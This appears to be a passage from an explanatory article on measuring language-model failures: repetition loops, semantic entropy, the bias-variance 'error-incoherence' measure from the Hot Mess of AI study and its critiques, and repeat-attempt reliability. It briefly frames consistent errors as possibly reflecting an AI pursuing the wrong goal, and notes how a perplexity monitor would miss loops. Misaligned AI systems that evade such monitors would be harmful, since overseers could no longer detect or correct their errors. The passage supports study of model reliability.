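A loop rate is the share of responses that fail a stricter test for repetition. With the threshold that Pipis and colleagues used, 20 copies of a 30-token sentence would take up 600 tokens, or 2% of the maximum length, so an occasional repeated phrase would not count. All models need the same length limit, because a longer response has more room for a loop. The test also misses loops that change their wording. If OpenThinker3-1.5B had kept rephrasing its point about sorted pairs, it might have passed without making any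 more progress.

Counting sequences doesn't help detect unreadable reasoning, which may never repeat itself. Researchers can instead ask people or another language model to grade each passage on a scale from clear to unintelligible. The grade depends on the judge, since a passage that mixes English and Chinese may be clear to a bilingual reader and to a language model but not to most people. DeepSeek's measure, the share of words in the intended language, is more objective, but nonsense written entirely in that language would get a perfect score.

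Perplexity cannot replace these measures because it is high for one of the two main kinds of breakdown, random nonsense, and low for the other, loops. In a loop, the model assigns each repeated token a probability close to 1, so a monitor that checked only for high perplexity would rate the loop as better than normal writing.

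## How is disagreement between repeated answers measured?

Loops and nonsense appear in a single output, but researchers need several answers to the same question to measure disagreement. Two such measures, semantic entropy and error-incoherence, are zero when a model gives the same wrong answer every time. As models get larger, these repeated errors make up a growing share of their errors on short factual questions.

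### Semantic entropy

Farquhar and colleagues calculate semantic entropy in three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to a question from one model, changing only the random seed.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other in the context of the question. A second language model judges this.
3. Add up the probabilities of the answers in each group, rescale the totals so that they sum to 1, and calculate their entropy.

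With P(c) for the rescaled probability of meaning c, the formula is

semantic entropy = −Σ P(c) · ln P(c)

If token probabilities are not available, P(c) can be the share of answers in the group. Farquhar and colleagues found that this discrete version works about as well. Suppose eight of ten answers mean Canberra and two mean Sydney. The entropy is −0.8 ln 0.8 − 0.2 ln 0.2, or 0.50 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The entropy would be 0 if all ten answers had the same meaning, and ln 10, or 2.30, if each had a different one.

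The grouping step can cause false alarms. LLaMA 2 sometimes answered "1 October 1998" and sometimes "1998" when asked when a British broadcaster launched its digital service. The full date entails the year but not vice versa, so the method put the answers in different groups and flagged a correct answer.

Long answers need an extra step because two biographies of the same person may differ only in which facts they mention. Farquhar and colleagues split each biography into single claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and calculated the entropy of these answers together with the original claim. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) uses a simpler version that samples the whole text 25 times and classifies each sample as entailing, contradicting or neutral towards the claim. A sample that omits the claim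 presumably counts as neutral, so this version may register disagreement where there is none.

### Accuracy and cost

In the original tests, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.790 across 30 combinations of model and question set. Entropy calculated on the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning, reached 0.691. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

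The average hides a large difference between kinds of error. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, sampled 15 answers to each question that a model had got wrong. They called the error self-consistent if all 15 had the same meaning as the model's greedy answer, and inconsistent otherwise. The table gives the range of AUCs across four models and two question sets. The probes were trained and tested on the same question set.

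| Detector | Inconsistent errors | Self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe on the model's hidden states | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |
| The same probe plus one on a second model | 0.89–0.98 | 0.81–0.93 |

Semantic entropy was almost bound to fail on self-consistent errors, because the researchers selected these errors for having answers that agreed. How common such errors are matters more. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, inconsistent errors became much rarer as model size increased, while the number of self-consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly.

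The last row of the table suggests running the answer through a different model as a remedy. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Part of the gain may come from the second model's greater factual knowledge, but even the small Llama-3.2-3B raised the AUC for Qwen2.5-7B on science questions from 0.83 to 0.85. Llama-3.1-70B raised it to 0.88.

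Sampling also takes a lot of computation. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) puts the minimum at five answers per question, which takes at least five times as much computation as a method that needs only one. Grouping the answers adds more, because ten answers that all differ require up to 90 checks of whether one entails another. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) also warns that answer probabilities can change a lot when the model changes slightly, which makes the entropy less reliable.

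Comparing several answers does not always predict success much better than examining one. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) tested how well various signals predict whether Qwen3-4B can solve a maths problem in at least one of five attempts. Each signal was scored by its F1, averaged over solvable and unsolvable problems. Semantic entropy from five answers scored 0.75, a simpler measure of agreement between the five scored 0.78, and the lowest token probability in a single answer scored 0.76. A version of the model trained to decide before answering whether to attempt the problem scored 0.80, using about 151 tokens per question. Maths may be an unfavourable test for semantic entropy, because final answers are mostly numbers and grouping them by meaning adds little.

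A semantic entropy probe, which Kossen and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs only one pass through the model once it is trained. For training, they sample many answers to each question, label the question as high or low in entropy, and fit a linear probe that predicts the label from hidden states. Even a probe that predicted entropy perfectly would miss self-consistent errors, because their entropy is low. *OpenHalDet* (2026), a benchmark for hallucination detectors, includes a method under this name but trains it on whether answers were correct. That version could learn to catch self-consistent errors, but its score measures how well hidden states predict mistakes, not how well they predict entropy.

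### Splitting error into bias and variance

Error-incoherence comes from Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*. They wanted to know whether capable AI systems will fail consistently, as if pursuing the wrong goal, or unpredictably, as a "hot mess". They adapted a standard decomposition from statistics:

error = bias² + variance

error-incoherence = total variance / total error

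Bias measures how far the model's average answer is from the correct one, and variance measures how far individual answers are from that average. Total bias and total variance are sums over all questions in a test.

One way to calculate them uses the Brier score, the squared distance between the probabilities a model gives to the possible answers and the correct result. Suppose a model gives the correct answer in six of ten attempts and the same wrong answer in the other four. Write a correct answer as (1, 0) and a wrong one as (0, 1), so the average answer is (0.6, 0.4). Then

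bias² = (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32

The squared distance from the average is 0.32 for each correct answer and 0.72 for each wrong one, so

variance = 0.6 × 0.32 + 0.4 × 0.72 = 0.48

The total error is 0.80 and the error-incoherence is 0.48/0.80, or 0.6. The semantic entropy of the same ten answers is 0.67 nats. The table gives both measures for other sets of ten answers.

| Ten answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence | Semantic entropy |
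|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 right | 0 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| 9 right, 1 wrong | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| 6 right, 4 with one wrong answer | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| 6 right, 4 with different wrong answers | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.23 |
| 1 right, 9 with one wrong answer | 1.62 | 0.18 | 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 10 with one wrong answer | 2.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Semantic entropy can be computed without an answer key, so it can be used to warn of possible errors on new questions. For the same reason, it cannot distinguish nine right answers out of ten from nine identical wrong ones. Error-incoherence can, but only on tests with known answers. If all ten answers are identical and wrong, both measures are zero, and only the bias shows the error.

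The table also shows that, oddly, error-incoherence equals the model's accuracy when there is only one wrong answer. If the model gives the right answer with probability a, the error is 2(1 − a) and the variance is 2a(1 − a). Dividing the variance by the error gives a.

Hägele and colleagues' main results use a different version, based on the logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer. Its values can be very different: for six right answers and four identical wrong ones, each given with full confidence, it is almost exactly 1, because its averaging method strongly favours the majority answer. The effect is weaker when a model spreads its probability over several options, as the researchers asked the leading models to do. The researchers report that both versions show the same trends.

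### What the Hot Mess experiments found

The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, sampling at least 30 answers per question. The tasks included GPQA (hard science questions), MMLU, and SWE-bench, in which a model repairs real software and unit tests check the result. For GPQA and MMLU, they put one of ten sets of worked examples before the question and sampled three answers with each set, for 30 in total. Some of the measured variance therefore comes from changes to the prompt, not from random sampling.

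The clearest finding is that errors are more incoherent when models reason for longer or take more actions. Models also reason longer on harder questions, so the researchers compared attempts at the same question to control for difficulty. They split the attempts at the median length, and the longer half was clearly more incoherent but about as accurate as the shorter half.

*Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper*, a post on the forum LessWrong, offers an alternative explanation. Long chains of plausible reasoning may support more of the answer options than short ones, which may support only one or two. The pattern would then reflect the questions rather than the models. The experiment can't rule this out because it compares attempts that happened to be long with ones that happened to be short. Giving models a larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for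 all except Sonnet 4, so longer reasoning does not seem to cause scatter by itself.

The effect of model size depends on how hard the question is. As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence on MMLU fell for easy questions but stayed level or rose for the hardest ones, though the trend for the hardest questions was noisy. Gemma 3 behaved similarly on the hardest MMLU questions, but Llama 3 did not. Tan and colleagues found that inconsistent errors became rarer with size, which resembles the trend for easy questions.

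Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an algorithm that moves step by step towards the minimum of a function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance. But these networks used greedy decoding, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated attempts at one problem.

Averaging E independent answers divides the variance by E and leaves the bias unchanged, so it should lower error-incoherence. In the six-right example, averaging four answers cuts the variance from 0.48 to 0.12 and the error-incoherence from 0.6 to 0.27. The researchers sampled 320 answers per GPQA question from o4-mini and averaged their probabilities in groups of up to 32, and error-incoherence fell as predicted. Averaging does not help an AI agent whose actions cannot be undone.

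### Can the share rise just because bias falls?

Error-incoherence, the share of error due to variance, can rise even when variance falls. On the hardest questions, larger Qwen3 models had less bias and less variance than smaller ones, but bias fell faster, so variance made up a larger share of a smaller error. In the first rows of the table, a model that improves from six right answers out of ten to nine has less variance and lower semantic entropy, but its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. A rise in error-incoherence with model size is therefore not evidence that larger models vary more.

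The share also doesn't have to rise as models improve. It fell on easy questions, possibly because the errors that remain there are mostly consistent. A faulty answer key would produce consistent errors, because a model that always gives the true answer to a question with a wrong key is marked wrong every time.

This objection applies less to the finding about longer attempts. When each attempt picks one option, two groups of attempts with the same accuracy have the same Brier error, so a larger share means the answers varied more.

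RobertM makes a related criticism in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a LessWrong post from February 2026. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as extremely incoherent although it is almost never wrong, while a broken model that always gives the same answer would count as perfectly coherent. RobertM argues that the paper relies on the everyday meaning of "incoherent" to draw conclusions about dangerous AI, and points out that Gemma 3's incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of MMLU questions.

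In the comments, members of the research team accepted part of this criticism but defended the measure itself. One agreed that the term "coherence" had caused confusion and that some of the writing overstated the implications. The current version of the paper uses the narrower term "error-incoherence". In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues write that they care mainly about what errors look like, not how often they occur. The summary now describes the relationship between error-incoherence and model intelligence as inconsistent.

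That is a reasonable defence, but it means the share should be reported alongside separate figures for bias and variance, which would show whether a model had become more erratic or only less biased.

### Being right every time

A user who needs a dependable answer cares about both kinds of error. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues measured how often models are right on every attempt. Their 544 questions are easy for most people. In one, the model has to count the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants that change names, order or visual details.

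Each model answered every question six times. For a question with c correct answers, the researchers calculated the chance that four answers drawn from the six are all correct:

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The result is 1 for six correct answers, 1/3 for five, 1/15 for four and 0 for three or fewer. Multiplying the results for the four questions gives the family's score, which is the chance that all 16 answers are right. One wrong answer in 24 attempts lowers a family's score from 100% to 33%, while its ordinary accuracy is 96%.

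The five best models were right 96–98% of the time on a single try, but their average family score was 85.8%. If errors were independent, a model with 97% accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time. The actual scores were higher because errors were concentrated in a few questions.

A low family score can reflect consistent errors as well as scatter. Averaged over all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times. For the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, almost all of the shortfall came from such questions. At its low reasoning setting, it solved 97.9% of the questions at least once in four tries and 90.7% on all four. At its highest setting, it solved 97.9% at least once and 97.5% on all four. More reasoning therefore removed nearly all of its scatter but none of its consistent errors. Semantic entropy could not have detected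 those errors.

The variants also differ from simple rewordings because some have a different correct answer. A model may fail one variant because that variant is harder. In one family of variants about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant and rarely failed the other three.

These scores probably understate reliability on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had failed. People answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly on one attempt, but nobody tested them on repeats or variants, so there is no comparable human score.

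### Scatter without inconsistent representations

Disagreement between repeated answers does not by itself show conflict inside the model. *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* takes incompatible answers to one question as a sign that the model has no stable underlying belief, but the answers alone cannot show this either.

In the toy model that gives Sydney a probability of 57%, Canberra 35% and Melbourne 8%, sampled answers would have a semantic entropy of about 0.88 nats and an error-incoherence of about 0.42, although they all come from the same hidden state. Under greedy decoding, both measures would be zero.

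The statistical account of hallucination also predicts scatter for a fact that a model never learned, such as an obscure person's birthday. The model's representations may be consistent but contain no information about the date.

Hidden states diverge between attempts once the model has written different tokens, so the states halfway through two different answers will differ even if the model started from the same state both times. The divergence can therefore be a result of the different tokens rather than their cause.

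Rewording the question is a more informative test because the hidden states can then differ before the model writes anything. However, any change to the input will change the hidden states somewhat, and that difference may not affect the answer. Ruscio and Thompson's transfers between wordings are stronger evidence because they changed the answer.

Several mechanisms can produce the same amount of scatter. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, another LessWrong post, suggests that an AI agent may lose track of an early instruction, fail to look for information it needs, or weigh its goals badly. It proposes repeating the instruction just before the decision, which should correct only the first failure. The post reports no results for this proposal, and Hägele and colleagues did not study mechanisms.

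Consistent answers also do not show that a model's internal representations agree. When asked for the capital of Australia, a model can answer "Sydney" ten times out of ten while "Canberra" can be decoded from its middle layers.
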